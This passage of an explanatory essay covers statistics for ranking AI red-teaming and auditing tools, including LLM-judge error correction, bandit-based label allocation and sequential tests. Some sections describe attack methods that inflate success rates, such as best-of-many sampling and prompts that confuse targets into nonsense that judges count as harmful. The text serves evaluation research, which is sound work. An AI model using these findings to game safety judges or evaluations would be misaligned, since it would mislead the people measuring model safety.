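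The two methods disagree when a promising tool has few labels and a mediocre one has many. Wilson ranks a tool with 70 successes out of 100 above one with 9 out of 10, because its lower bound is slightly higher. With a Beta(6,4) prior, the second tool ranks higher, because its estimated true rate is 75% and the first tool's is 69%. More testing raises a tool's lower bound even if its success rate stays the same.

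This slows down good newcomers. A new tool that gets 90% of its cases right overtakes the tool with 80 out of 100 after about 16 labels under Beta(6,4) shrinkage, but needs about 23 under the Wilson bound. In Miller's code, a tool with no labels starts at zero, below every tool that has ever succeeded. Miller later offered a Bayesian alternative, which he describes as much more flexible, in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012).

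The Wilson bound makes most sense when choosing a bad tool would do much more harm than missing a good one. A company that relies on one tool as its last check before releasing a model may reasonably prefer a tool that is almost certainly decent to one that is probably better but might be poor. The shrunken estimate is better for everyday choices.

### Combining the methods

A good ranking can use shrinkage to order the tools and a low threshold to decide which ones get a numbered place. The threshold could be the point where a tool's own labels carry as much weight as the prior, which is 10 effective labels in the invented population. Tools below it should still be listed, marked as provisional, with their estimates and label counts. The threshold then matters much less, because crossing it changes a tool's status but not its estimate.

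The threshold should apply to effective labels and require a minimum number of different behaviours or target models. Otherwise a tool could qualify by finding the same flaw ten times. The maintainers should choose these numbers before they see the scores. They should also supply the first labels themselves, because a provisional tool that few people use may never collect enough.

In the invented population, 40 effective labels are enough for a fairly reliable overall order. A tool's rank does not prove that it is better than the tool below it. Showing that one tool is 10 points better than another requires either the 356 independent labels per tool or a paired comparison on a couple of hundred shared cases. If neither is available, the ranking should show the two tools as tied.

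## What if the labels themselves are wrong?

All of these label counts assume that the labels are correct. Random errors, such as a judge sometimes giving different verdicts on the same response, average out over many cases, but systematic errors, such as a judge's leniency, do not.

### How a worse tool can score higher

Two error rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the score that a tool will get on average:

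expected score = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose one tool has a true success rate of 40%, and its judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. A better tool has a true rate of 50%, but its judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. Their expected scores are

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54%

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%

With 20 labels each, the worse tool scores higher about 64% of the time. With 500 labels each, that rises to more than 99%, so extra labels only make the wrong order more likely. Shrinkage doesn't help either, because it leaves the bias in place.

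The same judge can have different error rates on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two models truly succeed, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. The measured attack success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each model. So it isn't enough to check that a judge is equally accurate on everything it scores.

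If the error rates are the same for every tool, the expected scores stay in the right order, but the gaps between them are multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the first judge, a 10-point gap becomes 6 points and takes almost three times as many labels to detect. Even careless mistakes shift the scores. If a reviewer gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, a tool with a true rate of 90% has an expected score of 82%.

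Error rates probably differ between tools. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one model's unusual way of refusing for compliance, but rarely made this error on other models. They also warn that some attacks confuse the target into producing nonsense, which common judges tend to count as a success. A red-team tool that works this way would get credit for harm it didn't cause.

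### Eight judges on the same responses

Judges also disagree because researchers often don't define what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to an existing judge.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges from this literature on the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two language models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every response. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the judges' labels, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

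Six of the judges put the two models within a percentage point of each other, but the other two differed on which was weaker. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise successful attacks, gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation filter gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation filter's gap remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

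In the published counts behind the HarmBench result, the classifier caught 17 of the 22 human-labelled successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3. Its TPR therefore differed by almost 40 percentage points between two models from the same developer. Most of the successes it missed were fake news or fake reviews.

A judge's overall rate can also look right when its individual verdicts are wrong. The moderation filter counted 58 successes, not far from the human count of 48, but only 13 responses were in both counts. Many of the responses that only the filter counted were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

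Some of the disagreement was about definitions rather than mistakes. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an obviously absurd story about pirates, which some judges flagged as violent and others dismissed as parody. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

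The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. The choice of judge didn't affect every conclusion, since all eight judges rated a second attack as more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 points. Poor judges can still produce the right ranking when the gaps are that large, but the top entries in a ranking are usually much closer.

### One try or 392

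A success rate can be inflated even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new method got 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising one, while the established method got a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries will include at least one success 98% of the time. So the comparison is little help in judging which method is better.

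They also tested repetition alone by sending each request, unaltered, 50 times to one of the safer models from another study. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of that study's 17 attack methods had a reported rate of 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new method should beat simple repetition before anyone calls it an improvement.

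Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, a method that gets 392 tries has a 98% chance of at least one false success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this happening with real attacks. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had accepted as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The attack that looked best in one comparison worked by making many attempts and keeping the one that a judge rated most harmful. That attack came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its accepted responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

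The study also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, they did only slightly better than a coin toss. This probably makes judges look worse than they usually are, because one judge had already mislabeled every harmless response in the sample as harmful. But judges could do this badly against attacks that select for exactly this kind of response. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

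### Undoing a judge's errors

If the two error rates are known, the formula for the expected score can be turned round:

true rate = (score − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For the two tools in the reversal, this gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 40% and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 = 50%, which restores the right order. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. People estimate the judge's error rates by checking some of its verdicts by hand.

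With few checks, the correction is very unstable. Suppose people check the first judge on ten real successes and ten real failures. It should accept about nine of the successes and three of the failures. But there is about a 15% chance that it will accept five or more of the failures, and about the same chance that it will accept one or none. If it accepts nine successes, the corrected rate is (0.54 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 10%, when it also accepts five failures, and 55% when it accepts only one. The true rate is 40%, and adding more machine labels would not fix either estimate.

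Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

(s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁)/(TPR − FPR)²

Here s is the observed score from n machine labels, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes that people checked. More machine labels reduce only the first term. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes the whole error grow quickly as the judge gets worse. If people check ten real failures and ten real successes, the first tool's corrected rate has a standard error of 16 points. With 100 of each, it is still 5 points.

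Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every tool saves money, but it can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the verdicts uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a test in which two language models answered biology questions with known answers, so their true accuracy was available. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second. An AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval for that corrected gap excluded zero.

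The cause was that the judge assessed one model much more accurately than the other, with a TPR − FPR of 0.38 versus 0.09. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the gap between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model and reporting how much they differ, but that check can miss a problem. On maths questions, the two models were almost exactly tied and the judge's error rates didn't differ detectably, yet applying the same correction to both put one model 9 points behind. When safety tools have similar scores, a shared correction could easily put the wrong one first.

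### Many cheap labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimation uses the human checks more directly. An AI judge labels all the cases, people label a random sample of them, and the two are combined:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the checked cases)

The weight λ sets how much the judge's labels count. If it is zero, the estimate is just the human average.

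Suppose the judge accepts 54% of several thousand cases. People check a random 100 of them and accept 42%, while the judge accepts 57% of the same 100. The judge's rate on the sample is 3 points above its overall rate, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many successes. With a weight of 0.58, the estimate becomes 42 + 0.58 × (54 − 57), or about 40%. The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages, and one is subtracted from the other.

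Fiedler gives the best weight to use when machine labels are plentiful. For the first tool, that weight is 0.58. As a judge gets worse, the weight falls towards zero and its labels stop affecting the result, whereas the inverse correction divides by a number close to zero. The table compares approximate standard errors for the first tool, in percentage points, assuming unlimited machine labels and randomly chosen human checks.

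| Method | 20 human checks | 100 human checks | 200 human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 11.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Inverse correction | 15.0 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 8.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

With this judge, the inverse correction is less accurate than ignoring the machine labels. The correction makes sense mainly when one set of checks can be used for many tools, which requires the judge to have the same error rates on all of them.

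Prediction-powered estimation is safer, but it can't correct for a very bad judge. On Fiedler's biology questions, it got the direction of the gap right but estimated the size at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

How much a judge can reduce the need for human labels depends on how closely its labels match them. If the correlation between the two is ρ, then even with unlimited machine labels, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. For the first tool, ρ² is about 0.35, so 100 human labels are worth at most 153. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which made each human label worth about 1.5 in its simulations. A judge would need a ρ² of at least 0.9 to make each one worth ten.

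People can also choose which cases to check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that it is efficient to collect more human ratings on the types of case where the AI judge predicts those ratings poorly. For an auditing tool, that might mean checking subtle manipulation more often than obvious requests for weapons.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole rankings. Its method, PP-Rank, is for platforms where people compare answers from two AI models at a time and earlier votes influence which models are compared next. In tests on ten language models with simulated voters, 10,000 votes alone were enough to establish which model was best in 52% of trials. Adding an AI judge raised this to 74%.

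In a separate simulation with four models, PP-Rank used the judge to cut the cost of running expensive models while keeping the ranking about as precise. A perfect judge, which gave the exact probability of every human preference, saved 53%. A judge halfway between perfect and uninformative saved 14%, and an uninformative one saved almost nothing.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that human feedback can't be phased out, because people's preferences are partly unpredictable even to a very good judge. Normally, four times as much data halves the error in an estimated win rate. If the share of votes on a particular pair of models falls towards zero, the error for that pair can't keep shrinking that fast, though it may still shrink. A ranking of safety tools that relied on an AI judge would face the same limit, so every tool would need a continuing supply of human checks.

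All these methods treat the human label as correct. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator may not know enough to recognise a false claim about an unfamiliar country. If the people checking a tool share a blind spot, the resulting errors will carry over into the corrected score.

### Is success the right thing to label?

Correct labels can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful test requests about political activities. Answering one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A tool can get a high success rate on requests like these without exposing any danger.

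Even when every success is real, a ranking by attack success ignores how often a method also succeeds against safe models. Kaur puts a number on what that leaves out. Suppose a method succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against an acceptable one. The evidence from one failed attempt, in bits, is

|log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

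| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Failed attempts | Evidence in bits | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 | 1 |

All three methods would tie if ranked by their success against unsafe models, but one failure by the first method is better evidence than five by the second. One success by the first method is also better evidence than five by the second, because it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 9, while each success by the second multiplies them by only 1.06.

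These rates are illustrative. Measuring real ones would require some test models known to be safe and others known to be unsafe. Each attempt also has to be a whole independent campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each building on the last answer, has made one attempt.

A fixed set of prompts usually provides much weaker evidence. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a test needs for a harmful model to have less than a 5% chance of passing without a harmful response. If the model gives a harmful response to one prompt in 100, the test needs 299 prompts. For one in 1,000 it needs 2,995, and for one in 10,000 it needs 29,956. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, that shows only that its harm rate is probably below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

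Those numbers hold only if the judge catches every harm. If it catches only half, the required number of prompts doubles, because a missed harm is counted as a clean response.

An auditing tool can be scored by how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. A common measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run on a safe model gets a better safety score than one on an unsafe model. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) argues that AUROC can penalise the stronger auditor.

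Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. An AI auditor questioned each model, and an AI judge graded the conversation. With a medium-sized judge, replacing a medium-sized auditor with a larger one lowered AUROC for all three sizes of target model, from 0.970 to 0.890, from 0.995 to 0.905 and from 1.000 to 0.995. They explain that the larger auditor pushed the ordinary models harder, so their scores fell. The modified models' scores were already near the bottom of the scale and couldn't fall much further, so the two groups overlapped more.

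The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only ten runs, and the intervals for the two auditors overlap widely. With a larger judge, the stronger auditor did better on the smallest target, slightly worse on the middle one and equally well on the largest.

The lower AUROC is fair if the tool is for comparing models but may be unfair if it is for finding weaknesses in one, so a single ranking can't serve both purposes well. As Kaur's argument implies, an auditor that makes both models fail is less useful to a company that wants to know which one is safer. But a company that wants to find and fix weaknesses in one model benefits from an auditor that can make it fail even when it is labeled "safe". That label only means that the model still refuses some requests, so the extra failures may be real problems.

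### The failures that users don't see

Users can check whether the problems a tool reports are real, but they usually don't find out about the problems it misses. So even honest feedback mostly measures the share of a tool's reports that are correct. It provides little information about recall, the share of real problems that the tool finds.

In software security, *Veritas* (2026) tested several tools on programs with 20 known flaws. One long-established tool, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, raised no false alarms but found only two of the flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found seven but raised many false alarms. User feedback would strongly favour the first tool, even though it found fewer flaws.

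Some tools leave real flaws out of their reports, so even careful users can't see these misses or give feedback on them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes security tools that discard a suspected flaw if a second check doesn't confirm it. In some circumstances, one of them omits flaws that its AI model rates with confidence but reports those it rates as only suspicious.

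Tests with planted or known flaws can measure recall, but false alarms are harder to measure. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used 265 code changes with a known flaw in each. It doesn't automatically count other reported problems as false alarms, because the code may contain real flaws that nobody has listed. But recall alone is a poor basis for a ranking. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a tool can reach any recall by flagging more, so recall should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

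The maintainers of a ranking can estimate how many problems a tool missed by checking a random sample of the cases where it found nothing. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 models and flags 50, of which 45 are flawed, so 90% of its flags are correct. An expert then audits 95 of the 950 unflagged models and finds flaws in five. That suggests the tool missed about 50 flawed models in total and caught only 45 out of about 95, or 47%.

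This estimate is rough, since the 95% Wilson interval for five flaws in 95 audits puts the tool's recall between 29% and 68%. Rare flaws are even harder to detect. If only one unflagged model in 1,000 had a flaw, 95 audits would find no flaws 91% of the time.

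## When should a tool be promoted, and which tool should get the next label?

There are too few expert audits to cover every tool equally, so someone has to choose which tool gets the next one. That choice is often based on the ranking. People promote the top tool, which means giving it more use, trust or visibility, and its new users then supply most of the new labels. So today's ranking partly determines which tools will have good evidence next month.

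### How a good tool gets dropped

Suppose an established tool has so many labels that its score stays at 60%. A newcomer with a true success rate of 70% gets two trial cases, and from then on people use it only while its score is at least 60%. It fails both trial cases 9% of the time and gets just one right 42% of the time. Either result puts it below 60%, so people go back to the established tool and the newcomer gets no more labels. Even if it gets both right, later failures can push its score below 60%. Overall, people eventually abandon the better tool 69% of the time.

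Shrinkage doesn't prevent this. With a Beta(6,4) prior, one success in two trials gives the newcomer an estimate of 58%, which is still too low. A minimum-sample threshold helps only if someone supplies the missing labels.

People who follow this rule are also unlikely to notice their mistakes. A lucky newcomer's score falls towards its true rate as it gets more labels, so promoted tools often disappoint. But nobody collects the labels that would correct an unlucky newcomer's bad score. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) offers a correction for low-ranked entries in league tables, whose scores tend to be too low.

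*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy rule, which always picks the current leader, can stay on a worse option permanently. But greedy rules work better when there are many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) studies problems with at least as many options as the square root of the number of trials, such as 100 tools sharing 10,000 labels. In its simulations, a greedy rule beat a more careful one that used too many trials on poor options. With many options, some good ones will start well, and the greedy rule quickly moves past the others. That may be enough for someone who needs one good tool, but the ranking will still underrate many good tools that started badly.

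### Giving uncertain tools another try

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The simplest remedy is to use the leader most of the time but give a fixed share of cases, such as 10%, to tools picked at random. This gives every tool a chance to recover, but the random trials go to hopeless tools as often as to promising ones.

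Thompson sampling directs the trials better. It takes four steps:

1. Calculate each tool's posterior from its prior and its labels.
2. Draw one true rate at random from each posterior.
3. Give the next case to the tool with the highest draw.
4. Add the new label and repeat.

Suppose the established tool has 60 successes in 100 and the newcomer has failed both its trials. With a Beta(6,4) prior, their estimated success rates are 60% and 50%. But the newcomer's posterior is so wide that it still produces the higher draw, and so gets the case, about a quarter of the time. If it keeps failing, its share of cases shrinks.

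An upper-confidence-bound rule gives the next case to the tool with the highest plausible true rate. The upper ends of the 95% Wilson intervals are 69% for the established tool and 66% for the newcomer, so the established tool gets the next case. If its score stays at 60%, its upper end will drop below 66% once it has about 260 labels, and the newcomer will get another try. Many versions also widen the intervals slowly as the total number of labels grows, so no tool is excluded permanently.

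This is the opposite of ranking tools by the lower end of the interval. Among the four tools compared earlier, the one with 80 successes in 100 has the highest lower end and the lowest upper end, so it is the safest to rely on and the least useful to test again. The tool with 4 of 4 has the lowest lower end and the highest upper end, so it should get the next test, but nobody should depend on it yet. Publishing only one of these orders will mislead some readers.

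Relying on an uncertain tool in a real audit is risky because it may miss a danger that the established tool would have caught. A company can avoid this risk by running both tools on the same case and acting on the established tool's verdict. This still produces labels for the uncertain tool, though the company pays for the extra run and for checking the results.

### Halving the field on a fixed budget

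A bad tool's failures do no harm on a test set, so the aim is to find the best tools. Testing every tool equally is fair, but it wastes much of the budget on clearly inferior ones, as *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out. That waste can be expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) cites a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost roughly $40,000.

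Successive halving divides the budget equally between rounds and eliminates the worse half of the tools after each one. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) credits the method to Karnin and colleagues, who published it in 2013. The number of new labels for each tool in a round is

budget/(tools left × number of rounds)

With 16 tools and 640 labels, there are four rounds of 160 labels.

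| Round | Tools left | New labels per tool | Total per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 150 |

Equal testing would give each tool 40 labels. If two tools have true rates of 60% and 70%, the worse one scores higher about 14% of the time with 40 labels each, but only 3% of the time with 150 each.

A good tool is most likely to be eliminated in the first round. If the other 15 tools come from the invented population, where true rates average 60%, a tool with a true rate of 80% has about a 10% chance of being eliminated after its first ten labels. At a true rate of 90%, the chance is below 2%.

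*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes successive halving as close to optimal when every option is equally noisy. If nobody knows the budget in advance, the 2015 paper suggests starting with a small one and doubling it until the result is good enough. At worst, this uses about twice the budget that was needed.

### Scores from uneven testing

These rules put labels where they are most useful, but they also bias the tools' average scores. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the averages tend to be too low when better early results lead to more trials.

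Suppose tool A has a true rate of 70% and tool B has 60%. Each gets one case, and the leader gets a third, with ties going to A. If A fails and B succeeds, B gets the third case and A's score stays at zero. If A succeeds, it gets another case, which on average pulls its perfect score down. So bad luck persists while good luck gets diluted. Nie and colleagues' formula for A's bias is

−½ × A's rate × (1 − A's rate) × B's rate = −½ × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = −6.3 points

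A therefore averages 63.7% instead of 70%. By a similar formula, B averages 56.4% instead of 60%.

The top score in a ranking can still be too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier paper's title misleading, because its result covers only a tool chosen in advance and scored at a time fixed in advance. Stopping when a tool looks good biases its score upward, and so does picking the tool with the highest score. For example, a tool with a true success rate of 60% that is tested until its first success scores 77% on average. A promoted tool's score usually has both of these upward biases as well as the earlier paper's downward one, so it could be too high or too low.

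Collecting two labels each time a tool is tested removes the bias from uneven testing. One label helps decide what to test next, and the other is used only for the published score. But half the labels then don't count toward the score, and in Nie and colleagues' shorter simulations, the average squared error was 1% to 35% larger than with the biased averages. They also propose a statistical correction that removed at least 82% of the bias in those simulations, but it requires knowing the exact selection rule and adding some randomness to it.

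As with picking a winner, a Bayesian estimate needs no correction here if the prior is right and the calculation includes every label. PP-Rank, which combines people's votes with an AI judge's verdicts, also accounts for uneven label collection.

### Checking often and stopping when ahead

A team considering a new tool will probably check the results every few days and switch as soon as the new tool is clearly ahead. An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team checks once. With ten evenly spaced checks, the rate is about 19%.

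Checking a whole ranking repeatedly also raises the risk of error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their rank intervals 200 times as results arrived. Two standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% and 51% of runs. When the intervals were checked only once, at a planned time, the same methods erred in less than 4% of runs.

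Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often people check the results and whenever they stop. They measure evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and, on every case, bets a quarter of the current capital that the newcomer will beat the established tool. The capital grows by a quarter if only the newcomer is right, shrinks by a quarter if only the established tool is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the newcomer isn't truly better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the capital is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

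The team can check after every case and promote the newcomer when the gambler's capital reaches 20. A record of 27 wins and 10 losses is enough, because it brings the capital to 23. An ordinary two-sided test carried out once would accept 25 wins and 12 losses, which bring the capital to only 8. The team needs somewhat stronger evidence because it can stop at any time.

Khosravi and Huo run such bets for every pair of models and average them to test whole orderings. Their method discards an ordering when the bets against it have won enough, then reports what all the remaining orderings have in common. It reported a false statement in 1.6% of the runs with six tied models.

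It also lets evaluators stop testing a model early without losing the guarantee. In data on 395 language models, deciding whether each one belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Most were clearly not contenders. Among the 20 best, half of the true differences between pairs were still unresolved halfway through the test.

This suits successive halving, but the set of models has to be fixed in advance and a dropped model can't return. A ranking that adds new safety tools every month would need a different design.

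*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated runs of the same benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the order of ten models in 9 of 20 runs differed from their order over all 20. All the changes involved three closely matched models. The paper's method, BB-EDGE, established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two complete runs. The fastest rival method with the same guarantee needed six runs.

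In simulations of 100 successive runs with ten models, some of them tied, paired t-tests with a standard correction for multiple comparisons made at least one false claim in 21% to 30% of simulations, against a target of 5%. A rival anytime-valid method made false claims in less than 1% of simulations when all the cases were alike and independent, but in 39% to 90% when the cases were related, the models had different strengths, or both. BB-EDGE made no false claims in any of the four settings.

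BB-EDGE can also require a lead large enough to be useful. With a margin of 1 point, it no longer ranked the top model on GSM8K above the second, because their scores differed by only 0.7 points. These results apply only to the benchmark's own cases, so on AuditBench the same method couldn't show which auditing tool is better at finding new behaviours.

When there is plenty of data, a test that allows repeated looks can be almost as sensitive as an ordinary one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An anytime-valid test left five of the nine pairs unresolved, compared with four for an ordinary test.

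### A rule for promotion

A significance test limits false promotions, but it ignores the cost of keeping a worse tool. A promotion rule should weigh both mistakes. Let q be the probability that the newcomer is better by a useful margin. Let a be the cost of promoting it when it isn't, and b the cost of keeping the established tool when the newcomer is. Promotion has the lower expected cost when (1 − q) × a is less than q × b, which means

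q > a/(a + b)

If a wrong promotion and a missed one are equally bad, the team should promote the newcomer when q exceeds 50%. The threshold rises to 80% if a wrong promotion is four times as bad as a missed one, and falls to 20% if a missed promotion is four times as bad as a wrong one.

In the table, the established tool has 80 successes in 100, the useful margin is 5 points, and both tools have a Beta(6,4) prior. Every newcomer has an observed score of 90%.

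| Newcomer's record | Chance that it is better | Chance that it is at least 5 points better (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 36 of 40 | 82% | 56% |
| 90 of 100 | 96% | 79% |
| 180 of 200 | 99% | 89% |

Nine successes out of ten are enough if a missed promotion is four times as bad as a wrong one. If a wrong promotion is four times as bad as a missed one, even 90 out of 100 is not quite enough. The rule is a simplification, because how bad a mistake is depends on how much better or worse the new tool is.

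A missed danger usually does much more harm than a false alarm, so a less accurate tool can be the better one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The established tool catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 safe models, while the new tool catches 90 and wrongly flags 135. The new tool is right about fewer models overall, 85.5% compared with 93.5%. But it catches ten more dangerous models and raises 90 more false alarms, so it is the better tool if a missed danger does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

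The promotion level should be low if the newcomer is almost certainly no worse at catching dangers, because a wrong promotion then wastes only some money and reviewers' time, while a missed promotion lets dangers through. The level should be higher if the newcomer might catch fewer dangers than the tool it replaces, because a wrong promotion could then also let dangers through. Running both tools and investigating whatever either one flags avoids much of this risk, but causes more false alarms.

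When q passes the chosen level, the team should test both tools again on fresh cases before making the switch permanent. The calculation may have used a poor prior, and the newcomer's maker may have tuned the tool on the old cases. Before running both tools on the same new cases, the team should freeze their versions and decide how many cases to use and what result would confirm the promotion. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 180 shared cases. The team shouldn't keep repeating the test until the newcomer passes, but an anytime-valid test would let the team add cases to the same comparison.

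Gao and colleagues apply a similar plan to whole groups. They pick a likely top four from pilot runs and use only later runs to confirm that choice. In one simulation, this reduced the average number of confirmation runs from 24 to 12, because the method had to compare only the chosen four with the other six.

Correcting the scores is less useful for choosing a tool. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments in which a company picks the best of several options. Uncorrected averages worked best for choosing, but the best method for predicting how well the winner would do depended on how much the options differed. They also warn that a correction can add so much noise that the company can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile.

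### When there are no fresh labels

Sometimes nobody can get fresh labels, because the available experts already know the answers or the budget has run out. A team can instead set aside half the existing labels for a retest, but it then has to choose a tool using only the other half, which makes the choice worse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) simulated a job-training experiment with 13 sites. Choosing the best site from half the data instead of all of it reduced the chosen site's average true benefit by more than a quarter.

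One proposal is to use all the data to choose a tool and then correct the winner's score. A tool wins only if it scores higher than the runner-up, so its winning scores follow only the part of the bell curve above the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true rate that would put half of those winning scores above the observed score and half below it.

Suppose the winner scored 80% with a standard error of 5 points. If the runner-up scored 70%, the winner's corrected score is 79.8%, because it would probably have come first without much luck. If the runner-up scored 78%, the winner's corrected score drops to about 73%. That is below the runner-up's raw score, but it isn't a reason to switch to the runner-up, because the method only estimates how good the winner is. Switching because of the corrected score would be a new selection that needs its own correction.

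When the top scores are close, the intervals around these estimates can be extremely wide. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method, which limits the estimate to a range wide enough to allow for all the competitors. In 50 US urban areas, they estimated how much more children would earn as adults if their families moved to the neighbourhoods with the highest estimated opportunity. Before correction, the average gain was 12.3 places on a 100-point income scale, and the 95% intervals averaged 1.1 places wide. The original correction reduced the gain to 8.2 places and widened the intervals to 21.5. The hybrid method gave a gain of 10.3 places, with intervals averaging 3.6.

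Unlike shrinkage, this correction needs no prior. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, 95% intervals from empirical Bayes with a bell-shaped prior contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some areas and just over 80% in others.

But the correction assumes bell-shaped noise of known size, which is a poor assumption for a tool with ten labels. Berman and colleagues also found the hybrid intervals wider than necessary in their simulations, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that they don't narrow to ordinary intervals even when the winner is obvious. With few labels, shrinkage is probably the better choice if there is a sensible prior.

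Neither method can show whether a result will hold in new conditions. In the real job-training experiment, the best site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the US Department of Labor tried the same programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. The winner's curse explains little of this difference, because the original site had been so far ahead that Andrews and colleagues' correction changed its estimate by at most $3. They concluded that the programme really had worked better at the original site, perhaps because that site had close ties to local employers.

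## How can a ranking be gamed, and what makes that harder?

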